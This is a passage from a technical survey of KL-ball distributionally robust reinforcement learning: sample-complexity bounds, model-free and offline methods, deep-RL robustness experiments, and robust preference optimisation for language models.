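Suppose an action leads to a state of value 10 with probability 0.99 and to a failure state of value 0 with probability 0.01. If the learner draws 100 samples, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is a failure. An ordinary learner then values the action at 10 instead of 9.9. A robust learner with δ = 0.1 also computes 10, because no model in the KL ball around the sampled distribution allows failure. Its error is much larger, because the ball around the true nominal model allows a failure probability of about 0.08, which makes the correct worst-case value 9.2.

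Exponential tilting also magnifies errors in the estimated frequency of bad outcomes. Seeing one failure in the 100 samples instead of none lowers the nominal estimate by 0.1 and the worst-case value by 0.8. A second failure lowers the nominal estimate by another 0.1 and the worst-case value by another 0.3.

Wang and colleagues argue in a 2023 paper that any method needs at least 1/p samples, because in the worst case the learner has to know every next state that can occur. With p = 0.01, it takes about 460 samples to see a given rare transition with 99 per cent confidence. The learner usually doesn't know p and can't estimate it reliably from the data, since the rarest transitions may be missing.

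*Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si, 2025) cites an earlier result showing that if p has no lower limit, the error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/β) for any β of 2 or more. With β = 4, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of the usual four times.

### From exponential bounds to 1/p

Early guarantees for KL balls contained the factor exp(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 22,000 for γ = 0.9 and has 44 digits for γ = 0.99. Later work replaced it with powers of 1/p. The 2026 preprint by Wang and colleagues lists bounds proportional to 1/p² and then to 1/(pδ). The second bound grows without limit as δ approaches zero. The robust problem becomes the ordinary one in that limit, so the growth must come from the proof.

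In May 2025, Li and colleagues proved a bound of order

|S||A| / (p (1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

for every positive radius. Their uncertainty set is s-rectangular, with a shared KL budget for all the actions in a state. The previous bound for such sets grew with |S|²|A|², partly because the best policy may have to randomise and there are far more randomised policies to consider. The new argument has three steps:

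1. Because the robust Bellman update is a contraction, the error in the final values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error of a single update applied to the true values.
2. The error of a single update is at most 9/(1 − γ) times √(L/(np)), where L is a logarithmic term.
3. Multiplying the two and solving for n gives a requirement proportional to 1/(p(1 − γ)⁴ε²) for each state-action pair.

When an outcome has probability p, the relative error in its estimated frequency is roughly 1/√(np). Relative error is the relevant measure because tilting multiplies each frequency by a weight, which leaves its relative error unchanged.

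The theorem's constants are too large for planning an experiment. With 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01, it requires about 5 billion samples per state-action pair to guarantee a policy within 1 of the optimum at 95 per cent confidence. The theorem is more useful as a guide to how the required number of samples grows. In an inventory problem, Li and colleagues found that the error fell in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem predicts. In a second test, they increased the number of states from 10 to 1,000 while keeping the number of samples per pair fixed, and the error grew no faster than the logarithmic term.

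### How the cost depends on the radius

A bound with the factor 1/p at every radius can't be right for very small balls. The 2026 preprint by Wang and colleagues corrects this for separate balls around each state-action pair. For δ up to 1, it proves that the ordinary requirement multiplied by

min{ exp(2δ/p), 1 + 2√δ/p, 2/p } + √δ/(1 − γ)

is enough, up to constants and logarithms. If δ is below both (1 − γ)² and p, this multiplier is less than 9, so robust learning costs the same order as ordinary learning. For γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01, both limits are 0.01.

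For radii from 1 − γ up to log(1/p), the preprint also proves that every algorithm needs at least the ordinary requirement multiplied by

max{ 1, δ exp(δ)/(1 − γ), δ²(1 − γ)/p }.

The proof constructs pairs of problems that are hard to tell apart. With too few samples, any algorithm has more than a 1 in 8 chance of missing the target accuracy on at least one of them. An adversary with radius δ can make an event of nominal probability exp(−δ) certain, so the robust value may depend entirely on what happens in that event. But the simulator follows the nominal model, so the event occurs in only a fraction exp(−δ) of its samples, which is one way to interpret the factor exp(δ).

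The table gives both multipliers for γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Radius δ | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 26 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 8 |
| 1 | 111 | 27 |
| 2 | 174 | 74 |
| 4 | 646 | 546 |

Li and colleagues' bound corresponds to a multiplier of 1,000 in every row. The new bound's multiplier is much lower for small balls and approaches 1,000 as δ approaches log(1/p), about 4.6.

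The two columns agree for small and large radii but not in between. Robust learning is certain to need more data than ordinary learning only above δ = 0.1. From 0.01 to 0.1, nobody has shown whether it does. The columns differ most at 0.1, by a factor of more than 30. (The preprint's introduction bounds the gap by the larger of 1/(1 − γ) and (1 − γ)/p, which is 10 here, but its detailed rates contradict this.) With p = 0.0001, the factor at the same radius is over 300.

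The lower bounds also apply only when the target error ε is very small. For γ = 0.9 and δ = 1, ε must be below about 0.0025, while values can reach 10. Someone who accepts an error of 0.1 may need less extra data than the table suggests.

When the radius is at least log(1/p), the problem becomes worst-path planning. The agent then needs only about |S||A|/p samples, whatever the target accuracy, because further samples of a transition it has already seen add nothing. In this example, that is 100 samples per state-action pair, far fewer than the 100,000 that ordinary learning needs for ε = 0.1.

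This saving requires knowing that the radius is past the threshold. Suppose δ = 4.61 and an outcome with true probability 0.01 has frequency 0.008 in the sample. The threshold computed from the sample is then log(1/0.008), or 4.83, so robust value iteration on the observed frequencies still solves an ordinary KL-ball problem. Applying the worst-path equation directly avoids this.

### Total variation and chi-square balls

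Learning with the other common balls doesn't depend on p in the same way. The best rates that the 2026 preprint cites for total variation are of order

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)² ε²) × min{ 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ) }.

This never exceeds the ordinary requirement. With γ = 0.9, it equals the ordinary requirement up to δ = 0.1 and is a fifth as large at δ = 0.5. For chi-square balls, the multiplier lies between 1 + δ/(1 − γ) and 1 + max{δ, √δ}/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, that range is 2 to about 4.

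A single action that fails with probability p shows where the difference comes from. The learner estimates p from n samples and computes the worst-case failure probability in a ball with δ = 0.1. The table gives the approximate standard error of this worst-case probability, multiplied by √n, for samples large enough to contain many failures.

| Nominal failure probability | Total variation | Chi-square | KL |
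|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 1.27 |

In a total-variation ball, the adversary adds 0.1 to the estimated failure probability. This leaves the sampling error unchanged, so the error shrinks like √p as the true failure probability p falls. In a chi-square ball, the adversary multiplies the sampling error by a factor that grows like 1/√p, which cancels the shrinkage. In a KL ball, the factor eventually grows almost as fast as 1/p, so the error slowly increases as failures become rarer. For a single decision with a failure probability of 0.01, the KL ball is only slightly harder to learn than the chi-square ball.

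### Learning without a model

All of these methods estimate and store the transition probabilities, which can take on the order of |S|²|A| numbers. A model-free method such as Q-learning stores only one number per state-action pair, Q(s, a), which is its current estimate of the pair's value. After each sampled transition to a state s′, it moves this number a small step towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The target is right on average because the ordinary Bellman equation is linear in the transition probabilities.

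The dual formula for a KL ball isn't linear, so putting observed frequencies into it gives a "plug-in" estimate that is wrong on average. With one sample, the KL ball contains only the observed outcome, so the "worst case" is the value of that next state. For the risky action, this averages 9, the nominal mean. An agent that updated this way would be doing ordinary Q-learning, with no robustness.

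More samples reduce the bias slowly. For δ = 0.1, the plug-in estimate averages 8.60 with two samples and 8.28 with four, while the correct value is 7.43. On average, the estimate is never too cautious, because the worst-case value is a convex function of the nominal model.

The 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues removes the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo, which adds up corrections between successive sample sizes. To estimate the worst-case next-state value for a state-action pair, the algorithm takes these steps:

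1. Draw a random level N, which equals k with probability g(1 − g)^k for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. Draw 2^(N+1) next states from the simulator.
3. Compute the plug-in estimate from all of them and subtract the average of the plug-in estimates from the two halves.
4. Divide the difference by the probability of having drawn that level, and add the value of the first sampled next state.

For the risky action, the difference in step 3 averages 8.60 − 9 = −0.40 at level 0 and 8.28 − 8.60 = −0.32 at level 1. Over all levels, the averages add up to −1.57. Dividing each difference by its level's probability offsets how rarely that level is drawn, so the estimate averages 9 − 1.57 = 7.43. A single estimate can be far from this average. With g = 5/8, a draw at level 0 that contains one success and one failure gives either 6.5 or −3.5, depending on which came first.

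High levels need many samples, so the expected number of samples is finite only if g is above 1/2. But a large g makes high levels rare, and dividing by their small probability produces huge estimates. The proof that the variance is finite therefore requires g below 3/4. An earlier version of the method used g below 1/2, so its expected number of samples was infinite. With g = 5/8, the new version needs ten samples on average to update one state-action pair. Half of these are reward samples, because the adversary can also change the reward distribution.

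The resulting guarantee requires on the order of |S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² p⁶ δ⁴) samples. With p = 0.01, the factor 1/p⁶ alone is a trillion. The proof also assumes that 1 − exp(−δ) is at most p/2, which limits δ to about 0.005 for this p. For δ in that range, the 2026 preprint shows that a learner with a stored model needs no more than the order of samples required for ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the difference between the two results probably comes from the method of proof. Wang and colleagues expect the number of samples needed to stay bounded as δ shrinks, and their experiments suggest that it grows with the fourth power of the horizon instead of the fifth.

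The 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues caps the level. The cap brings back a small bias, which shrinks exponentially as the cap rises. But the proof no longer needs a small radius, and the factor 1/p⁶ falls to 1/p². For total variation and chi-square balls, the same method has no factor of p.

Another approach changes the equation so that one sample per update is enough. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, replace the worst-case value with the earlier small-radius approximation, the mean minus √(2δ) times the standard deviation. The standard deviation isn't linear in the transition probabilities either, but it depends only on the mean of V(s′) and the mean of V(s′)², which are. The algorithm keeps a running average of each, m and h, and updates

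Q ← Q + α ( r + γm − γ√(2δ) √(h − m²) − Q ).

The running averages use a larger step size than Q, so they can keep up with the changing values while Q moves slowly enough to average out their noise.

Wang and Zhang prove that the error relative to the solution of the approximate equation shrinks like 1/√n. That solution differs from the exact robust values by at most γδ/(1 − γ) times the range of the approximate values. For γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.005, this bound is 4.5 per cent of the range. The guarantees require γ(1 + √(2δ)) to be below 1, so δ must be below about 0.006 for γ = 0.9 and below 0.00005 for γ = 0.99. They also apply only in the long run and don't give the number of samples needed for a given accuracy.

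In their inventory experiment, the approximation error grew roughly in proportion to δ up to 0.5, which is well outside the permitted range. Rare failures are a harder test. For the action that fails with probability 0.01, the nominal value is 9.9 and the exact worst case at δ = 0.1 is 9.20. The approximation gives 9.46, so it misses more than a third of the drop.

### Without a simulator

Offline learners have only a fixed set of recorded runs, so they can't collect more samples of an action that rarely appears in them. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study a case in which every transition distribution is a mixture of d known distributions with unknown weights. The KL ball surrounds the weights, like the earlier ball around the proportions of wet and dry floors. Their pessimistic method takes the worst nominal model consistent with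 the data, and then the worst model in the ball around it.

The guarantee needs a coverage assumption: the data must include enough of the situations that the best robust policy would meet under the worst-case model. If that model makes a robot drop objects more often, the records must show what happens after a drop, even if drops were rare when someone collected them. Liu and Xu also assume that p is positive and that the optimal dual variable never falls below some λ_min. With K recorded runs of H steps, the loss in robust value is then at most of order

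d H² C exp(H/λ_min) / (δ√K),

where C measures how good the coverage is. The corresponding bounds for total variation and chi-square have no exponential factor. For H = 10, this factor is about 3 if λ_min is 8.8, but 22,000 if λ_min is 1. Because the error falls only with √K, the number of runs needed grows with the square of the factor. The assumption therefore becomes very expensive near the radius at which the adversary can make the worst outcome certain, since λ approaches zero there.

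An online learner chooses its own actions but can't jump to a state of its choice. It collects data in the nominal environment, where it may almost never visit the states that matter most in the worst case. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, measure the learner's performance by robust regret, the total gap between the best robust value and the robust values of the policies it used while learning.

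Their extra assumption is that no model in the uncertainty set allows a transition that the nominal model rules out. Without it, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially, because the agent may have to prepare for states it can never visit during training. KL and chi-square balls satisfy this assumption automatically, while total-variation balls need a further assumption. Excluding new transitions therefore helps online learning, although it is a weakness when the nominal model omits transitions that can really happen.

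In large problems, the agent also has to represent values with a limited family of functions, such as a neural network of fixed size. A family that represents the ordinary values well may not contain the robust ones. Earlier theory usually handled this by assuming a small discount factor or linear transition models. Ghosh and colleagues instead assume that the family has a small robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times the agent can meet a situation where its past data fail to reveal an error in the robust Bellman equation. Their regret bound depends on this dimension and not on the number of states or actions, and the average regret per episode tends to zero.

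## Do policies trained against a KL ball hold up when the environment changes?

Policies trained against a KL ball often score higher than ordinary ones when a simulated robot's engines weaken or its joints stiffen, but the experiments rarely show that the ball causes the improvement. In many popular simulators, an exact KL ball contains only the nominal model, so any extra caution must come from something else. The evidence is easier to interpret in small problems where the changed environment lies inside the uncertainty set.

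### Tests inside the uncertainty set

Iyengar's optimal-stopping experiments are an early example. He ran two problems with 100 states and 10 decision steps, and one with 200 states and 20 steps. For confidence levels from 5 to 95 per cent, he set the radius by his chi-square formula and compared the robust policy with the ordinary one. The earlier figures, a 15 per cent loss against a worst-case value 2.5 times as high, come from the top of that range. (His printed formula for the ordinary policy's worst case lets the agent choose the best action again at every step, which would make the two policies equal. The plotted results suggest that his program kept the ordinary policy's own actions.)

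The data fixed the radius, so he could not have tuned it to make the results look better. But he measured both the loss and the gain relative to the estimated transition matrix. He could also have tested both policies on the true matrix he had used to generate the data, which is the environment they would have faced. With at least 10,000 observations per state on average, the two matrices were probably close, and the robust policy would probably have earned less under the true matrix too.

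*Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tests policies in changed environments. Its algorithm learns from one continuous run, without a simulator that can return to a chosen state. It updates running averages for the dual problem fastest, the dual variable more slowly, and the action values most slowly. The uncertainty set is defined using a family of divergences with a parameter k. Setting k = 2 gives half the usual chi-square divergence, and KL divergence is the limit as k approaches 1. The algorithm can't use k = 1, so none of these tests involves an exact KL ball.

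In Liang and colleagues' Cliffwalking task, a robot walks along the edge of a stretch of water to reach a goal. It gets a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for falling in. At each step, wind moves it in a random direction with probability p. The policies were trained at p = 0.5 and tested at values up to 0.9. A KL radius of 1.0 gave the best returns for p from 0.6 to 0.8, and a radius of 1.5 did better at p = 0.9. The more cautious policies moved away from the water first and took longer to reach the goal.

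If all four directions are equally likely, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 is a divergence of only about 0.19, for both k = 2 and KL, so every test was well inside the sets with the best results. However, a designer who didn't know the future wind would have had no way to choose between radii of 1.0 and 1.5 before the tests.

The robust policies also beat the ordinary one at p = 0.5, where the test environment was the same as in training. That can't happen if the ordinary policy is optimal for the return being measured. Training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. The test may not have done so, or the ordinary learner may not have finished learning. Either way, part of the robust policies' advantage may reflect a weak baseline.

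### Why deterministic simulators are a problem

Many simulators are deterministic, which means that a given state and action always lead to the same next state. As with the safe action, a KL ball of any radius then contains only the nominal distribution. If the next state has value v, the dual function is

g(λ) = −λ log exp(−v/λ) − λδ = v − λδ,

which is largest at λ = 0, where it equals v. Robust value iteration is then identical to ordinary value iteration.

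Changing the physics of a deterministic simulator usually produces a next state that had zero probability before, so the changed simulator lies outside every KL ball around the original. For example, a KL ball of any finite radius gives no guarantee for a pendulum that becomes even 1 per cent longer.

One remedy is to add noise to the nominal model. If the next position has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, shifting its mean by m gives a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²), so a ball of radius δ allows shifts of up to σ√(2δ). With δ = 0.1 and σ = 1 centimetre, the adversary can shift the mean by about 0.45 centimetres at each step. Covering a 5-centimetre shift at the same radius requires a σ of about 11 centimetres. The designer therefore has to choose both the noise and the radius carefully.

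Deep reinforcement learning can also make an agent cautious by accident. Searching for λ at every state and action is too slow in a large problem, so several methods train a neural network to predict it. If the network predicts a λ above zero in a deterministic simulator, the agent's target is lower than the true robust value by γλδ. Training should push λ towards zero, but any remaining error acts as a penalty. The size of this penalty depends on how well the network has learned and has no direct connection to what might change in the environment.

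The deep version of the algorithm by Liang and colleagues has a similar property. It uses k = 2 and a radius of 0.3, and its network predicts a threshold η instead of λ. If the next state is deterministic and has value v, the target is η when η is below v and v − 0.265(η − v) when η is above v, so an error in either direction lowers the target. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their approximate updates may produce lower targets and describe this as a robust way to update. Cart Pole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, is deterministic, so this error may be the only source of caution there.

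### Learning a random model of the transitions

*DR-SAC* uses a KL ball and learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions. In a continuous environment, each state-action pair typically appears only once in the records, and a single next state gives the ordinary value instead of the worst case. The method therefore trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that turns random noise into plausible next states. Each update has four main parts:

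1. Generate several possible next states for each recorded state and action.
2. Train a second network to predict the λ that maximises the dual formula over these samples.
3. Move the value estimates towards the resulting worst-case targets.
4. Improve the policy using the new values, as in ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC).

The autoencoder also works around the problem of deterministic simulators, although the paper introduces it to supply the missing samples. The states it generates differ from one another, so the adversary can reweight them. In a deterministic task, though, this variation comes from the autoencoder's imprecision. A perfect autoencoder would generate the same next state every time, and the policy would lose its protection against changes in the environment.

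Every method trained on data from the normal environment and was then tested under changed conditions, over 50 episodes per result. In Pendulum, DR-SAC scored 35 per cent higher than SAC when the pendulum's length changed by 20 per cent. In Lunar Lander, it scored 240 when engine power changed by 20 per cent, while every other method scored below 180. When engine power fell by 30 per cent, its score was 9.8 times SAC's. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because Lunar Lander scores can be zero or negative, and dividing by a score near zero gives a huge ratio.

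The gain is smaller on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. When the damping of its back joint was changed by up to 50 per cent, DR-SAC's average score stayed above 6,300, while SAC's fell below 5,950. These gains are useful, but whether the altered physics lay inside the KL ball depends on how much the autoencoder's samples vary.

Training with a network that predicts λ took less than 2 per cent as long as training with separate searches for λ, and the policies were about as robust or more robust. Their robustness is not so surprising, because an inaccurate λ can only lower the worst-case estimate. In three tasks, training took 2 to 2.5 times as long as SAC.

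### Changing the radius during training

A large radius can make early training difficult, since an agent that can barely walk has to plan for an adversary that makes it fall. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small radius and raise it as the agent improves. Their signal is the dual variable, because λ measures how much value the agent loses when the radius grows. After each round of training, the radius changes by

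−c [ (γ/(1 − γ)) × average λ + 2α(δ − δ_max) ],

where c is a step size, δ_max is the target radius, and α controls how strongly the rule pulls δ towards the target. The first term lowers the radius while robustness is still expensive.

The two terms balance before the radius δ reaches the target. With γ = 0.99, α = 10, a target of 1 and an average λ of 0.1, δ settles at about 0.5. Multiplying all rewards by ten would also multiply λ by ten, and the same rule would push δ to zero. So α has to suit the reward scale, although Satheesh and colleagues report stable results when they changed α by a factor of ten.

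They tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots with three standard algorithms: proximal policy optimization (PPO), deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and SAC. They trained each policy for a million steps with a target radius of 1. In the physics tests, they rescaled each physical parameter by a random amount in every episode, up to a limit between 10 and 50 per cent. The table gives some of the returns, averaged over five training runs, for the 10 and 50 per cent limits.

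| Algorithm and robot | Ordinary | Fixed radius of 1 | Self-paced radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 1,468 → 386 | 1,517 → 478 | 2,339 → 935 |
| PPO, Hopper | 1,083 → 416 | 529 → 267 | 1,280 → 474 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 1,625 → 611 | 477 → 293 | 2,015 → 636 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 675 → 353 | 815 → 415 | 993 → 555 |
| SAC, Hopper | 1,866 → 502 | 1,782 → 459 | 2,645 → 596 |
| SAC, Walker2d | 4,130 → 849 | 4,001 → 805 | 5,212 → 1,662 |

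The self-paced policies had a higher average than the ordinary ones in all 60 physics tests, while the fixed-radius policies did so in only 28. Many of the differences are uncertain, with overlapping confidence intervals, but the overall pattern strongly favours self-pacing.

It is less clear that the self-paced policies are more robust. With PPO on Hopper, the ordinary policy keeps 38 per cent of its return when the limit rises from 10 to 50 per cent, and the self-paced policy keeps 37 per cent. Across the twelve combinations of algorithm and robot, the self-paced policy keeps a larger share than the ordinary policy in six and a smaller share in six. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from being a better policy in general. This agrees with the training curves, where it often outperformed the ordinary policy.

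Satheesh and colleagues suggest that the worst-case perturbations add variety to the transitions and stop the agent from overfitting to "the deterministic nominal dynamics". I doubt this, because their agent collects all its data in the nominal simulator, and a KL ball around deterministic dynamics contains no other transitions. The published algorithm computes its targets from recorded transitions and has no model to generate alternative next states, so errors in the λ network are a more likely source of the differences.

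Such errors might also explain why a fixed radius hurts PPO so much on Hopper and Walker2d. If the network predicts λ = 1 with δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, each further step carries a penalty of 0.99, which nearly cancels Hopper's bonus of 1 for staying upright. Falling over ends the episode and avoids the penalty. HalfCheetah episodes don't end early, and PPO did slightly better there with the fixed radius. But DDPG also did better with the fixed radius on Hopper, so this can't be the whole explanation.

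### What caution costs

Robust policies have a reputation for giving up too much reward when the environment stays the same, and another experiment by Liang and colleagues shows the kind of trade-off that theory predicts. The agent holds a put option, a contract that pays more when the price of an asset falls, and decides at each of five stages whether to cash it in. The ordinary policy earned the most when the chance of a price rise was 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. The robust policies earned significantly more at 0.6 and 0.7, where waiting was riskier. If the agent trained at 0.5, the middle of the range, a change to 0.7 has a KL divergence of about 0.08, which is within even the smallest radius tested, 0.1.

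The deep-learning results show no such consistent reduction in return. At the 10 per cent limit, the mildest physics change that Satheesh and colleagues report, the fixed radius lowered PPO's return by about half on Hopper and 70 per cent on Walker2d. It lowered SAC's return by at most about 10 per cent on any robot, and raised DDPG's slightly or moderately on all four. The best robust policy for an uncertainty set doesn't depend on the algorithm used to find it, so training difficulties must account for much of PPO's reduction in return.

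A radius of 1 is also very large, since it would let the adversary raise the risky action's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.69. In a separate test on Hopper, small fixed radii gave too little protection and large ones made the policies too cautious, so a moderate fixed radius would have been a stronger baseline for the self-paced method. To choose one fairly, a designer could try several radii on one kind of disturbance, such as weaker motors, and then test the best one on another, such as a heavier load.

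All these physics tests measure the average return over random changes, so a policy with an excellent worst case could look mediocre.

### Does a KL ball beat the alternatives?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the set's shape. *DR-SAC* compares its KL method with Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI), which uses a total-variation ball, and usually scores higher. But RFQI also builds on a different learning algorithm, one that stays close to the actions in the recorded data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the ball from that of the algorithm. That algorithm did badly on Pendulum and HalfCheetah even without changes to the physics, and the paper suggests that the way the data was collected didn't suit it. RFQI also took 93 minutes on Cart Pole, against 4 for the KL method, because each update needed 1,000 optimisation steps instead of 5.

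Liang and colleagues gave RFQI and their own method the same radius, 0.3, for fairness, but equal radii don't make the sets equally large. An event's probability can rise from a nominal 0.1 to 0.4 in RFQI's total-variation ball and to about 0.33 in their k = 2 set, and only the total-variation ball allows new transitions. Their method matched RFQI on Cart Pole and did better on Lunar Lander.

On Cliffwalking, they also tried a set called R-contamination, in which the next state follows the nominal model with probability 1 − R and the adversary chooses it freely otherwise. Even with the best R from 0.1 to 0.9, the resulting policy performed much like the ordinary one, and worse at p = 0.8 and 0.9. They blame excessive caution, but the worst case is

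(1 − R) × (nominal mean) + R × (lowest value of any state).

The second term is the same for every action that doesn't end the task, so the agent behaves almost like an ordinary one with a smaller discount factor. This makes it more short-sighted without steering it away from the water.

Robotics engineers often use domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many simulators with different physics. Satheesh and colleagues include a baseline called domain randomisation, but it randomises the radius of the KL ball and leaves the physics unchanged. It still beat the self-paced method on Hopper with DDPG at every level of physics change. Real domain randomisation would have been well suited to their physics tests, because an engineer could have trained the policy on the same kind of random rescaling.

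The closest comparison is with soft-robust DQN, which Liang and colleagues tested on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. It trains on data from several models in the uncertainty set, and it performed about as well as their method when they weakened the engines, reduced the force on the cart or replaced some actions with random ones. But it needs data generated from all those models, which takes time and is impossible if the designer has only recordings from one environment. None of these experiments includes adversarial training, in which a second learning agent disturbs the first.

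### Robust preference optimisation of language models

When a language model adds a word to a text, the old text and the new word completely determine the result, so a KL ball around this transition would be useless. Robust methods for language models can instead put the ball around the preference data used in training.

In preference optimisation, each training example contains a prompt and two answers, one of which a person preferred. Training reduces a loss that is high when the model favours the rejected answer. Later users may have different preferences or ask different questions. A KL ball around the training examples contains other weightings of the same examples, and the worst weighting gives each example a weight proportional to exp(loss/λ).

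Suppose 90 per cent of the examples come from one group of users, with an average loss of 0.3, and 10 per cent come from another, with an average loss of 0.9. The ordinary average is 0.36. If δ = 0.1 and every example within a group has the same loss, the adversary raises the second group's share to 25.7 per cent and the average to about 0.45. Each of that group's examples then counts about three times as much as one from the first group, so training gives more weight to the minority's preferences. This reweighting is separate from the KL penalty that keeps the model close to its reference version.

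The same reweighting can hurt if the high losses come from mislabelled examples, because training then concentrates on the mistakes. Reweighting also can't add kinds of prompts that never appear in the data. A developer could test the method by training on one mixture of users or prompts and measuring how well the model matches people's preferences on another. This would measure robustness to changed preferences, not to physical changes such as a wet floor under a robot.
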